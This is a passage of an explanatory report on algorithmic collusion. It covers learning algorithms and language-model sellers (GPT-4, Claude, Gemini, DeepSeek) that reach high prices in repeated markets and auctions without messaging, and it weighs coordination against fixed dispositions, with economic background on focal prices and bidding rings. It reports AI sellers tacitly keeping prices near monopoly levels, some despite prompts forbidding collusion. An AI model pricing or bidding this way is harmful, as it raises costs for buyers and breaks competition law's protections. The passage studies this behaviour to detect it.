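The three-round example shows why. Suppose A and B see each other's bids and compute the profits they would have earned with every alternative. Against B's bids of 8, 8 and 10, A would have averaged a profit of 1 with a bid of 10, 1.67 with a bid of 9 and 3 with a bid of 7. Against A's bids of 9, 6 and 10, B would have done best with 8. In round 4, A therefore bids 7 and B bids 8, so they do not get stuck at 10. No tie above 6 can last between such sellers, because each can calculate that it would earn more by bidding one below the other if the other's bid did not change.

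In a reply to Asker and his co-authors, Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of asynchronous learners to whether they explore mechanically or randomly. They argue that asynchronous learners do acquire genuinely collusive strategies when they explore randomly. Asynchronous updating in a seller's code is therefore not enough to tell whether the seller's high price results from ignorance or from punishment.

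### Returning to low bids in auctions

Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz show in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* how asynchronous learners can repeatedly return to a profitable tie. Their bidders are buyers, so the collusive outcome is a low price. Two Q-learning bidders each value an object at 1 and choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. They store one estimated payoff per bid and remember no past bids, so they can't learn to respond to a rival's earlier bids.

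In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the losing bid. In a single auction, competition would lead both bidders to bid 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.90 or 0.95 in the first-price format. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, second-price bidders ended at 0.95, while first-price bidders ended at 0.24 on average. The two final bids were always equal, because a bidder that keeps losing earns nothing and goes on trying other bids.

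The threat of punishment would not explain this gap, because it requires nearly the same discount factor in both formats. If bidders threaten to return permanently to competitive bids, the paper's formulas give a lowest discount factor that sustains minimal bids of 0.49 in the first-price format and 0.51 in the second-price format.

Banchio and Skrzypacz favour an explanation that begins with two bidders tied at, say, 0.30, each earning 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing and starts trying other bids. If it also settles on 0.35, each earns only 0.325. The bidder that moved first still has the old, higher value for 0.30 in its table, so it tries 0.30 again. If the other happens to try a lower bid at the same time, both return to 0.30 or below.

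The auction format affects the bidders' incentives when their bids differ. If one bids 0.60 and the other 0.30 in a first-price auction, the winner gains by lowering its bid to 0.35, one increment above its rival, so the next tie is likely to form at a low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid.

The researchers also tested whether first-price bidders get stuck because fewer of the higher bids would increase their profit than in a second-price auction. From a tie at 0.20, only higher bids below 0.60 would. Allowing bidders to experiment only with adjacent bids barely changed the results, which is evidence against this alternative. When they instead pushed exploration towards low bids, second-price bidders also tended to end below the competitive level, which supports the researchers' own explanation.

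The market in the worked example is the same first-price auction with buyers and sellers reversed. When A and B both bid 10, each earns 3. If A then bids 9, it earns 5 until B also bids 9, after which each earns 2.5. A then returns to 10 because its old estimate of that bid's value, 3, is higher than the 2.5 it now earns.

Publishing the lowest bid that would have won removes the pull back toward low bids. With two bidders, that figure reveals the rival's bid, so each can update its estimated value for every possible bid at once. After both have moved from 0.30 to 0.35, they can calculate that 0.30 would now lose, so its estimated value falls and they have no reason to return to it. Instead, each gains by outbidding the other by one increment, and bids climb close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its Ad Manager auctions to the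 first-price format. The simulated benefit depends on bidders using the information to update the value of every bid.

At a discount factor of 0.99, adding a third bidder made low bids less common, but when the discount factor rose to 0.999, runs no longer ended at the competitive bid of 0.95. This makes patience a weaker test for enforcement, because greater patience helped bidders that had no memory and so could not punish anyone.

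### Experiments that fall into step

Sellers can also misjudge a price cut because they always try it at the same time as each other. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies this with bandit algorithms, which record only their own actions and what each one earned, not whether they have a rival. It calls the high prices that such sellers reach "naive collusion".

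They let two bandit algorithms, A and B, choose repeatedly between a high and a low price, which could be 10 and 9 in the worked market. If both bid 10, each earns 3. If both bid 9, each earns 2.5. If the bids differ, the lower bidder earns 5 and the higher bidder earns nothing. Let *s* be the share of rounds in which B matches A's bid, and suppose this share is the same whether A bids 9 or 10. A's average profit is then 3*s* from bidding 10 and 5 − 2.5*s* from bidding 9, so bidding 10 looks better if *s* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

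If the sellers experiment independently, a price of 9 looks better to A than 10, because it earns more whichever price B charges. If they experiment in unison, A tries 9 only when B does too, so it correctly records that 9 earned less than 10.

How often sellers reach high prices without coordinating depends on the randomness in their algorithms. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, picks the action with the highest average after adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It uses no randomness, so two identical copies with the same history make the same choice every round. Douglas and colleagues prove that such pairs always end at the high price. Pairs that keep experimenting randomly at a fixed rate never do in the long run. If the randomness fades over time, the outcome depends on chance while the sellers were still experimenting.

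A firm may have an innocent reason to choose an algorithm that can end at the high price. Permanent random experiments cost money, and Douglas and colleagues note that a seller without rivals does best in the long run with an algorithm whose randomness fades or that has none.

However, the effect is fragile. Bichler and colleagues tested a range of bandit algorithms in Bertrand markets and found that most reached competitive prices. Prices stayed high only when a few sellers all ran the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Markets that mixed algorithms quickly became competitive, even if one of the algorithms was UCB. They also cite work by Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai in which UCB sellers reached high prices only if their profit figures contained little random noise. This fits the mechanism, because noise gives identical sellers different histories. High prices of this kind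 are therefore most likely in self-play, where every seller runs the same algorithm.

### High prices that come and go

In the examples so far, a high price persists because sellers have a poor estimate of what a lower price would earn. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) shows how sellers can repeatedly raise their prices together because they misjudge how their rival reacts.

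Their two sellers maximise only current profit. Each one's sales are 1 − *p* + 0.7*r*, where *p* is its own price and *r* its rival's, and production costs nothing. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 0.77 and the joint monopoly price about 1.67. Each seller considers two models of its rival's price. One treats it as a constant, and the other as *a* + *bp*, so that it moves with the seller's own price. The seller estimates both models from past prices and combines the best price under each, giving more weight to the model that has been more profitable. A small random shock then changes each price.

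Under the second model, the most profitable price is

$$p = \frac{1+0.7a}{2(1-0.7b)}$$

If the seller correctly estimates that its rival doesn't react, then *a* = 0.77 and *b* = 0, and it charges 0.77. If it instead estimates that the rival matches its price exactly, then *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and it charges 1.67.

The shocks are independent, but they occasionally push both prices in the same direction for a while. Each seller then estimates that its rival follows its price, so it raises its own. Because both sellers do this, the estimates seem to be confirmed, and both prices rise quickly to near the monopoly level. The correlation disappears there. One seller cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and both prices drift back to 0.77 until the shocks happen to align again.

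These episodes closely resemble the price wars in Green and Porter's model, even though the sellers are too short-sighted to threaten each other. Even a nearly simultaneous price rise is therefore weaker evidence of coordination than it seems. Timing helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because episodes in the learning model begin at random, whereas a punishment of fixed length would end on schedule. The episodes become much rarer as sellers give less weight to each new observation, and disappear if both sellers treat the rival's price as a constant.

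### From learning algorithms to language models

In these simulations, bandit sellers that cannot observe a rival's bids can reach the same high price as sellers that punish undercutting. An observer therefore cannot tell from a high price, or from how long it lasts, whether the sellers are coordinating.

Results from simulated Q-learning sellers do not prove that language models learn in the same way. A Q-learning seller starts with no knowledge of markets and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. The language-model sellers studied by Fish and colleagues and by Lee start with written instructions, a short table of recent results and what they absorbed from their training text. Given the rules of the worked market, such a seller could calculate that bidding 9 earns 5 against a rival at 10 without trying it. It could also avoid 9 from the first round because its training text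 described price wars, and no table of past profits would explain that choice. Testing whether its bids follow its own past profits, as a simulated learner's do, requires experiments with the language models themselves.

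## Experiments with language-model sellers

A language-model seller could keep its price high because its training may have given it a fixed tendency, which no simulated learner has, to name a certain price and stay near it whatever its rivals do. Such a seller isn't enforcing high prices or responding to its past earnings. Several research groups have run repeated markets in which language-model sellers see past results but cannot exchange messages. Some of their findings cover more than the price level and help distinguish these causes of high prices.

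### Two prompts in a duopoly

Fish and colleagues first posted their study in January 2024 and published it in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2026. In the main experiment, two sellers running GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds in the logit market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The researchers had first tested five models as monopolists, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. Its high prices in the duopoly therefore probably don't come from an inability to work out what customers will pay.

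The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit prompt" added an instruction to explore many strategies but take no action that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Prices were higher with the profit prompt, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

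The undercutting prompt changed how the sellers used information they already had. When the researchers asked fresh sellers whether a price below the competitor's typically sells more, those with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials.

In markets with one seller of each kind, the seller with the profit prompt charged more and earned less than its rival, but it charged less than it would have against another seller with the same prompt. A seller that responds to lost sales would adapt to its rival in this way even with no plan to punish it, whereas a seller with a completely fixed price would not.

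Wording mattered even more in a first-price auction, where one clause in the prompt largely determined whether bidding was competitive. Two bidders who valued an item equally bid for it over 300 rounds, in 12 runs for each of two prompts. Bidders told that lower bids lead to lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids are more likely to win. If the two bidders had shared the wins equally and paid nothing, each would have earned 50%, the most they could both earn.

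Later runs with other models also produced high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the duopoly experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2 set to reason at length. Prices averaged 1.79, and sellers captured a little over 40% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, less than GPT-4 had. Bichler and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found prices close to the monopoly level.

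### Reactions to the rival's price

To look for reward and punishment, Fish and colleagues estimated how a seller's price depends on both prices in the round before. For sellers with the profit prompt, the result was

$$p_{i,t} = \alpha_i + 0.484\,p_{i,t-1} + 0.103\,p_{j,t-1}$$

where *i* is the seller, *j* its rival, *t* the round and α a constant for each seller and run. With the undercutting prompt, the two coefficients were 0.280 and 0.022. The researchers read the positive coefficient on the rival's price as consistent with a reward–punishment scheme, and the coefficient on the seller's own price as a sign that rewards and punishments last for several rounds.

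However, a reaction of this size would not deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70 for a single round. Under the logit formula, that seller's profit for the round rises from 32.7 to 35.5 in the study's units, a gain of 2.8. According to the regression, its rival then lowers its price by about 1 cent, and the reduction halves in each later round. If the first seller goes straight back to 1.80, the rival's lower prices reduce its profit by about 1.1 in total, which is less than the 2.8 it gained.

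The reaction is also smaller than the best-response baseline, which is the reaction of a rival that maximises only its current profit. Such a rival would charge about 1.61 if it expected a price of 1.80 and about 1.57 if it expected 1.70. It would therefore respond to the 10-cent cut by lowering its own price by about 4 cents, without intending to punish.

The regression measures the average response to ordinary price movements, so it could miss a rare but harsh response to a large cut. It could also indicate a reaction where there was none if both prices drifted in the same direction for some other reason. The constant α removes differences in average price between runs, but not a shared drift within a run.

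### Notes about price wars

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' written plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of sentences and found that 221 of the 239 were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of these came from sellers with the profit prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 markets. They replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average compared with the original runs. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038, so erasing the other notes can't explain the rise.

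This shows that a seller's plan influences its next price. It is weaker evidence that the seller fears retaliation, because the inserted sentences also included pricing advice. One recommended avoiding "drastic drops in our price", and another warned against constantly undercutting the competitor. A seller could follow this advice without considering how its rival would respond. A better test would have inserted a sentence that predicted a price war without recommending anything.

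### Patient and impatient sellers

If sellers keep prices high because they fear later losses, they should charge less when they care less about the future. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the undercutting prompt saying that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Prices averaged 1.685 over 12 runs, compared with 1.689 before. The sellers also wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the new sentence drew their attention to the future.

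This result is only weak evidence against enforcement, because the instruction didn't say how much to discount later profit. In this duopoly, the threat of a permanent return to competitive prices can sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor is at least about 0.39. A seller that merely prefers earlier profit could easily have a higher discount factor.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran a stronger version of this test, using prompts that told sellers to maximise profit over longer or shorter horizons. The sellers ran DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. Two sellers with the longer horizon settled about 22% above the competitive price, while two with the shorter horizon priced at the competitive level. In simpler tests, the same model had found the competitive and monopoly prices to within 5%, so a general inability to price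 is unlikely to explain the higher prices.

The contrast is consistent with enforcement and rules out a disposition to charge high prices regardless of instructions. But it could also arise if a model associates long-run profit with high, stable prices and short-run profit with undercutting, without predicting its rival's response.

When a patient seller competed with a short-sighted one, which looks only at current profit, prices were still about 10% above the competitive level. Fear of punishment can't explain the short-sighted seller's restraint. But when the sellers' goods differ, a short-sighted seller raises its price if its rival does, so a patient seller may gain from a high price without threatening punishment.

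Prices also depended on what sellers could see and whom they faced. They were only 7% above the competitive level when one seller had less access to its competitor's past prices. Against Q-learning sellers, they were 2% above that level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if the Q-learner was still adapting. Prices were higher, at 21% above the competitive level, when a larger model faced a smaller version, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

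Keppo and colleagues report that their main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, and that the model responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions may not work everywhere, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, as summarised by Lee, found that prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it among language-model sellers that chose quantities.

### Four models in one market

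Lee compared models from four providers under identical conditions. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds in a logit market, using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of all four. Lee ran each of the 11 possible compositions 20 times.

The outcomes in the table come from the last 50 rounds of markets with four copies of one model. The monopoly gain is monopoly profit minus competitive profit. The opening prices and reactions cover all the markets in which a model took part. The last column shows how often a seller cut its price in the round after a rival newly undercut it.

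| Model | Share of monopoly gain | Average price | Runs that settled | Opening price | Cut after a new undercut, from round 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 | always 2.50 | 18% |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 | always 3.00 | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 | 2.74 on average | 31% |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 | 1.87 on average | 30% |

GPT sellers earned less than competitive sellers would have, mostly because they charged too much. In 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and in two runs they fell below cost. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the rivals' prices and adjust if the gap grew too large. Under such a rule, prices follow whichever seller moved last, so they can be high and similar even when no seller has a reason to keep them high.

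The Gemini and Claude sellers opened at the same price every time, before they had seen any bids, so they cannot have learned this price from the market or adopted it in response to a rival. Copies of one model can therefore tie at a high price from the first round because they make the same choice.

In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00. Each earned about 0.034 a round, compared with the 0.082 it would have earned at the competitive price. A permanent price war at the competitive price would have more than doubled their profits, so the threat of one cannot have kept them at 3.00. The sellers nevertheless described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes, one that no firm had a reason to leave.

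The notes are a poor guide to prices across models as well. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude sellers in 4%, yet Claude markets captured far more of the monopoly gain. Fish and colleagues found that more talk of price wars went with higher prices within a single model, but that pattern did not hold between DeepSeek and Claude.

### The price leader earns less

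In mixed markets, sellers often undercut their rivals slightly and kept the extra profit. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's price averaged 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the monopoly gain and the Gemini sellers 59%.

Across the markets with two models, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's high starting price tended to lift the whole market, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more than Gemini did. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and others sell just below it. He reports the same order for the market with one copy of each model, though the profits he gives there put Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek.

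If the threat of retaliation were holding the price up, Gemini should have responded to being undercut, but after round 30 it did so about one time in five. Gemini and Claude responded more often in the first 30 rounds, cutting their price after about half of new undercuts. Those early cuts could have led sellers to expect retaliation and avoid larger cuts later. The small price gaps that remained mostly went unpunished.

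Tacit coordination should be easier among copies of one model, because each can better predict the others. On average, single-model markets captured 40% of the monopoly gain and mixed markets 31%, but this difference could be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together reached 92%, more than either reached alone, while the market with all four models reached only 2%. The four-model market's low result is the best supported of these differences, but it is borderline once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

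GPT also kept other models from settling. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

### Identical goods

The market that Bichler and colleagues studied is the closest to the one in the worked example because its goods are identical. As a benchmark, they first had every pair of seven standard learning algorithms compete for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception paired PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with an algorithm that chooses the best reply to its rival's past prices.

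UCB was the exception. Two UCB sellers ended with a price index of 0.93, close to the ceiling. They cannot have been punishing each other, because each seller's algorithm records only that seller's profit from each price. Douglas and colleagues attribute this kind of outcome to identical algorithms experimenting in step. Independent learners in this market can therefore reach high prices, although this is unusual.

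The researchers then gave language-model sellers one of two interfaces. A raw-history seller saw every price from the last 100 rounds, including its rival's, and named one price each round. A summary seller saw only a summary of its own results, and it set probabilities for its bids over the next 25 or 50 rounds.

When two raw-history sellers were paired, buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade, equivalent to an average price of about 9.1 in the worked market. With two summary sellers, buyers kept 95%, equivalent to an average price of about 4.3. One version of the summary interface used the profit prompt from Fish and colleagues and still produced competitive prices, so the prompt alone doesn't determine the outcome.

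The researchers changed one feature of the interface at a time in the logit market, with five runs per version, to find out which part mattered. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the model had to choose from a grid of prices or assign probabilities to them. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history each cut the price index roughly in half, and the full summary interface reduced it to 0.13.

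Enforcement could explain why information matters, because a seller has more trouble detecting a price cut if it can't see its rival's prices. Imitation would also make information matter, because a seller that habitually stays close to its rival's last price has to see that price.

In one run, a raw-history seller faced a simple program that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a round without a sale. From round 3 on, the language-model seller imitated the program, charging the same price. Because a tie counts as a sale, the program raised its price every round, and both sellers reached the price ceiling in round 21.

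There is good evidence that summary sellers explore prices independently. Bichler and colleagues built a simple rule that favours prices with good recent profits, is cautious about prices above the one it has used most, and mostly repeats its recent choices. The rule does not model the rival. When they substituted it for the language model, its final price differed from the model's by 0.020 on average, on a range from 0.10 to 0.36. Every alternative they tried did worse. The rule does not explain the behaviour of raw-history sellers.

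### Anchor-and-harvest

When Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history seller with a summary seller that updated every round, they observed a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller holds or keeps returning to a high price and the other sells just below it. In a run where each seller could see the other's prices, the raw-history seller charged the ceiling price in each of the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest.

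In the worked market, this would mean that B always bids 10, while A bids 10 in two rounds out of three and 9 in the third. A would average 3.67 a round and B only 2. A would earn 3 a round if it always bid 10, so its occasional cuts raise its earnings, and B does not punish them. A could earn 5 a round by bidding 9 every time if B stayed at 10. A might not do so because it predicts that B would abandon the ceiling if the cuts became more frequent, or because the program draws A's bids with some randomness.

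When the summary seller could not see its rival's price, the market moved in cycles. The raw-history seller kept returning to high prices, and the summary seller followed with slightly lower ones because it was still making sales. Sometimes the raw-history seller cut its price to win back customers. The winning price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, compared with 0.356 when prices were visible, but still well above the competitive level.

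Raw-history sellers eventually react to undercutting. One of them faced coin betting, an algorithm that uses the rival's price to calculate what every alternative would have earned. The algorithm kept its price one or two steps below that of the language-model seller, which kept its own price high for about 200 rounds before both prices fell. By round 300, the algorithm had earned 71% of the total profit. A reaction this late gives the rival little reason not to undercut.

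Each of these mixed pairings is a single run, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the patterns are equilibria. They point out that a seller can have profitable chances to undercut during a long period of high prices, and that a proper test would have to examine how rivals react when a seller undercuts.

### Adding sellers

In theory, collusion becomes harder to enforce as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues found prices about 22% above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages are hard to compare because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices also changes with the number of sellers. In the logit markets used by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, for example, the monopoly price is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it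 with four.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports a similar decline in repeated Dutch auctions, where the offer changes step by step until a bidder accepts it. Each bidder in effect chooses an acceptance price, much as it would choose a sealed bid. The language-model bidders coordinated on when to accept, but the supracompetitive outcomes faded as the number of bidders grew. Bidders with fixed but different acceptance prices would produce the same trend, because the most eager of five bidders will usually accept earlier than the more eager of two.

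Other experiments do not show a steady decline. Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly gain. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three sellers given the raw history repeatedly undercut each other and then returned to high prices, while four such sellers all charged the ceiling price from round 74 on. The model and the information it receives seem to matter at least as much as the number of sellers.

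### Coordination or disposition

The best evidence for coordination in these experiments is that sellers' behavior depended on their patience, but this evidence comes from changes in wording, which could also have altered a model's habits. The evidence for fixed dispositions is more direct. In Lee's markets, every copy of Gemini or Claude chose the same price before any interaction, and some Gemini markets settled at a price so high that the sellers would have earned more even in a price war. Several other results fit both explanations, and forcing a seller to cut its price would test the two explanations more directly.

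| Finding | Fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient sellers charge high prices and short-sighted ones do not (Keppo and colleagues) | Coordination | A threat about later rounds affects only sellers that care about them |
| Every copy of Gemini or Claude opens at the same price (Lee) | Disposition | The sellers have not yet seen a rival's price |
| Some Gemini markets settle at 3.00 (Lee) | Disposition | Competitive prices would earn each seller more |
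| Sellers with an established high price rarely respond to small undercuts (Lee; Bichler and colleagues) | Disposition | The seller that undercuts keeps most of its gain |
| A seller's price follows its rival's last price slightly (Fish and colleagues) | Both | Punishment, imitation and ordinary profit-seeking all produce a positive reaction |
| Sentences about avoiding price wars raise prices (Fish and colleagues) | Both | The seller may fear retaliation or just follow the advice |
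| Prices fall when the interface hides the rival's price (Bichler and colleagues) | Both | Enforcement and imitation both rely on seeing that price |
| Prices fall as the number of sellers rises from three to five (Keppo and colleagues) | Both | Enforcement gets harder, and one seller with a lower habitual price becomes more likely |
| Sellers in markets that settle usually charge the same price to the cent (Lee) | Both | Copies of a model can tie by making the same choice, and sellers that enforce a price can also tie |

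## Ties and correlated bids

Ties to the cent, like those in Lee's settled markets, are evidence of coordination only if they would be rare without it. In many markets they would be common even without coordination, because sellers have few prices to choose from or because one price stands out to all of them.

### Focal prices

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one informal experiment, he asked people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner they could not talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. A random pair of them would have matched about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time if everyone had tossed a coin.

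The players in Schelling's coordination games both wanted to match, but a seller that expects its rival to bid 10 would rather bid 9. A focal price can therefore explain how A and B both arrived at 10 without talking, but not why neither undercuts the other.

The best-known field evidence on focal prices comes from American credit cards in the 1980s. Most card issuers faced a ceiling on interest rates set by their state, and well over half charged exactly that ceiling. This could have happened without collusion if the ceiling was binding, meaning that competitive rates would have been above it and the law stopped issuers from charging more. Similarly, if the sellers' cost in the worked market rose from 4 to 8, a tie at 10 would be only two steps above cost and therefore competitive.

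Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, used a statistical model to separate issuers that matched a binding ceiling from issuers that tacitly colluded at a non-binding one. They concluded that tacit collusion at state ceilings was prevalent in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain as the market became national. An earlier version of the paper adds that collusion within a state was less likely when the ceiling or demand was high, and more likely when the market was more concentrated. These patterns are better evidence of collusion than the matching rates themselves, since there is no obvious reason why a habit of charging the maximum would vary with concentration or demand. The conclusion still depends on the model's estimate of what each issuer would have charged without a ceiling.

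Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the experimenter sets the costs. After earlier experiments had found no focal-point effect, *Collusion through price ceilings* reported on markets designed to make one as likely as possible. In these markets, collusion was as unlikely with a price ceiling as without one, and the one-shot equilibrium predicted prices fairly well.

Petrol prices provide weaker evidence. A study quoted in Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* compared eight cities in eastern Canada between 1999 and 2007 and found that price ceilings were associated with higher prices, but it could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. *Odd Prices at Retail Gasoline Stations* (Lewis, 2015) found that American stations charged more, and changed their prices less often, in places where more prices ended in odd digits, especially 5 or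 9, after controlling for other features of the local market. Lewis interpreted the odd endings as focal points. But stations that rarely reconsider their prices might also favour familiar endings, even if none of them is deterring the others from cutting prices.

### Why a ring might bid identically

A ring is a group of bidders who collude in an auction. McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, showed that a ring whose members cannot pay each other can do no better than have them all submit the same bid, because members do not know each other's costs and have an incentive to lie about them.

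For example, suppose each seller's cost in the worked market is instead 2 or 6 in every round, with equal probability, and only that seller knows which. The ring can punish any bid outside its scheme, but it can't check costs. If both sellers always bid 10, the buyer picks one at random and each seller earns 3 a round on average. If the lower-cost seller always won at 10, each would average 3.5.

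To let the cheaper seller win, the ring could tell sellers to bid less than 10 when their cost is 2. But a seller with a cost of 6 could pretend that its cost was 2. If it bids 10, it earns 1 on average, because it wins only when its rival's cost is also 6, and then only half the time. If it makes the low-cost bid instead, it earns an average of 2.25 when that bid is 9, 1.5 when it is 8 and 0.75 when it is 7. The low-cost bid must therefore be 7 or lower to make pretending unprofitable compared with bidding 10, and at 7 the sellers average 2.375 each per round. They earn more if both always bid 10, even though the more expensive seller then sometimes wins.

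If cartel members can pay each other, they can hold their own auction first and compensate the losers, so they no longer need to tie. *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, by Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, describes a similar result by Susan Athey, Kyle Bagwell and Chris Sanchirico for repeated markets with public bids. In the most profitable scheme that treats all sellers alike, everyone bids the highest acceptable price and the buyer chooses a winner at random.

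In the original worked market, both sellers always have a cost of 4, so their joint profit doesn't depend on which of them wins. A tie at 10 gives them the whole monopoly profit.

### Why many real rings avoid ties

Hendricks and colleagues list three drawbacks of identical bids: they waste profit when costs differ, they are hard to enforce, and they are easy to detect. The US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases of identical bidding in the mid-twentieth century, and the practice then became much less common. Bidding rings can instead take turns winning, while the other members stay out or submit phantom bids that they intend to lose. Robert Porter and Douglas Zona examined the bids that five firms submitted for Long Island highway contracts between 1979 and 1985. Prosecutors had linked the firms to bid-rigging, and Porter and Zona found evidence of phantom bids.

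A ring can take turns without losing profit. If A and B could abstain in the worked market, they could alternate selling alone at 10. Each would earn 6 every second round, which averages to the same 3 a round as a tie. However, the seller due to sit out can bid 9 and earn 5 instead of nothing, whereas undercutting a tie raises a seller's profit by only 2. If both sellers respond to any breach by bidding 5 forever, taking turns requires a discount factor of at least 0.61, compared with 0.44 for the tie. A shared bid is therefore easier to enforce than turn-taking in this market, although outsiders can notice it more easily.

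Comanor and Schankerman (1976), in *Identical Bids and Cartel Behavior*, argued that small groups of colluding firms are unlikely to keep submitting identical bids except in extreme circumstances. They said that government efforts to look for identical bids in highly concentrated industries were misplaced.

A 1961 executive order, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, required US agencies to report identical bids on advertised federal purchases of more than $10,000. The government expected publicity to discourage such bids and help enforce antitrust law. Reagan (1983) revoked the order in *Executive Order 12430*, saying that the reporting requirement had "proved ineffective" and used resources that could prevent more antitrust violations elsewhere. The revocation does not show that the reported bids were innocent. Rings may have stopped submitting identical bids once they knew that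 agencies would report them.

So a tie can be only weak evidence of collusion among human firms that talk to each other, since a careful ring would avoid one. Language-model sellers without a message channel would have to settle who goes first without talking before they could take turns, but they can tie at the ceiling without any such arrangement. The absence of rotation is therefore not evidence against coordination between them, although a tie does not establish coordination either.

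### Ties that need no coordination

Competition produces ties by itself, at 4, 5 or 6 in the worked market. Several other causes can produce them at any price.

| Source of ties | Example in the worked market |
|---|---|
| Coarse price grid | Two sellers that choose at random among seven prices tie in 14% of rounds. If they could bid in cents, they would tie in 0.2%. |
| Published ceiling | Both sellers name the largest number the rules permit. |
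| Common costs | Both sellers add half to their cost of 4 and bid 6. |
| Round-number habits | Both sellers could bid in cents but choose 10.00 over 9.87. |
| Shared training | Two copies of one model receive the same prompt and choose the same bid. |

These causes can reinforce each other. Some language models anchor their bids on the currency or on twice their cost, so two sellers with the same cost and the same anchor would both bid 8.

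### How many ties to expect

Suppose A and B each bid 10 in 60% of rounds, 9 in 20% and 8 in 20%, and choose independently. They both bid 10 in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds, both bid 9 in 4% and both bid 8 in 4%. They therefore tie in 44% of rounds without reacting to each other at all, and more than four in five of those ties are at 10. In general, if A bids *k* with probability *a*ₖ and B does so with probability *b*ₖ, the expected tie rate is

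$$T_0 = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Over thirty rounds, the example gives about 13 ties on average, and anything from 8 to 18 would be unremarkable. If an observer counted 24, chance would be a poor explanation. To put such an excess on a common scale, the observer can divide it by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{T - T_0}{1 - T_0}$$

The measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), and *T* is the observed tie rate. With 24 ties in 30 rounds, *T* is 80% and κ is 0.36/0.56, or about 0.64.

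The expected rate of ties rises quickly as sellers repeat the same bid more often. If two independent sellers each bid 10 in 90% of rounds and split the rest evenly between 9 and 8, they tie in about 82% of rounds. If each bids 10 in 99% of rounds, the chance of thirty ties in a row is better than even. An observer can therefore infer little from the length of a run of ties without also knowing how much each seller's bids vary.

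The formula also assumes that the probabilities stay the same over time. Suppose both sellers bid 8 for six rounds, then 9 for six and 10 for eighteen, because each runs a program that raises its bid on a fixed schedule without reacting to the other seller. Each seller's overall record is again 60% at 10 and 20% at each of the other bids, but they tie in every round instead of in 44% of rounds.

### Shuffling bids between sessions

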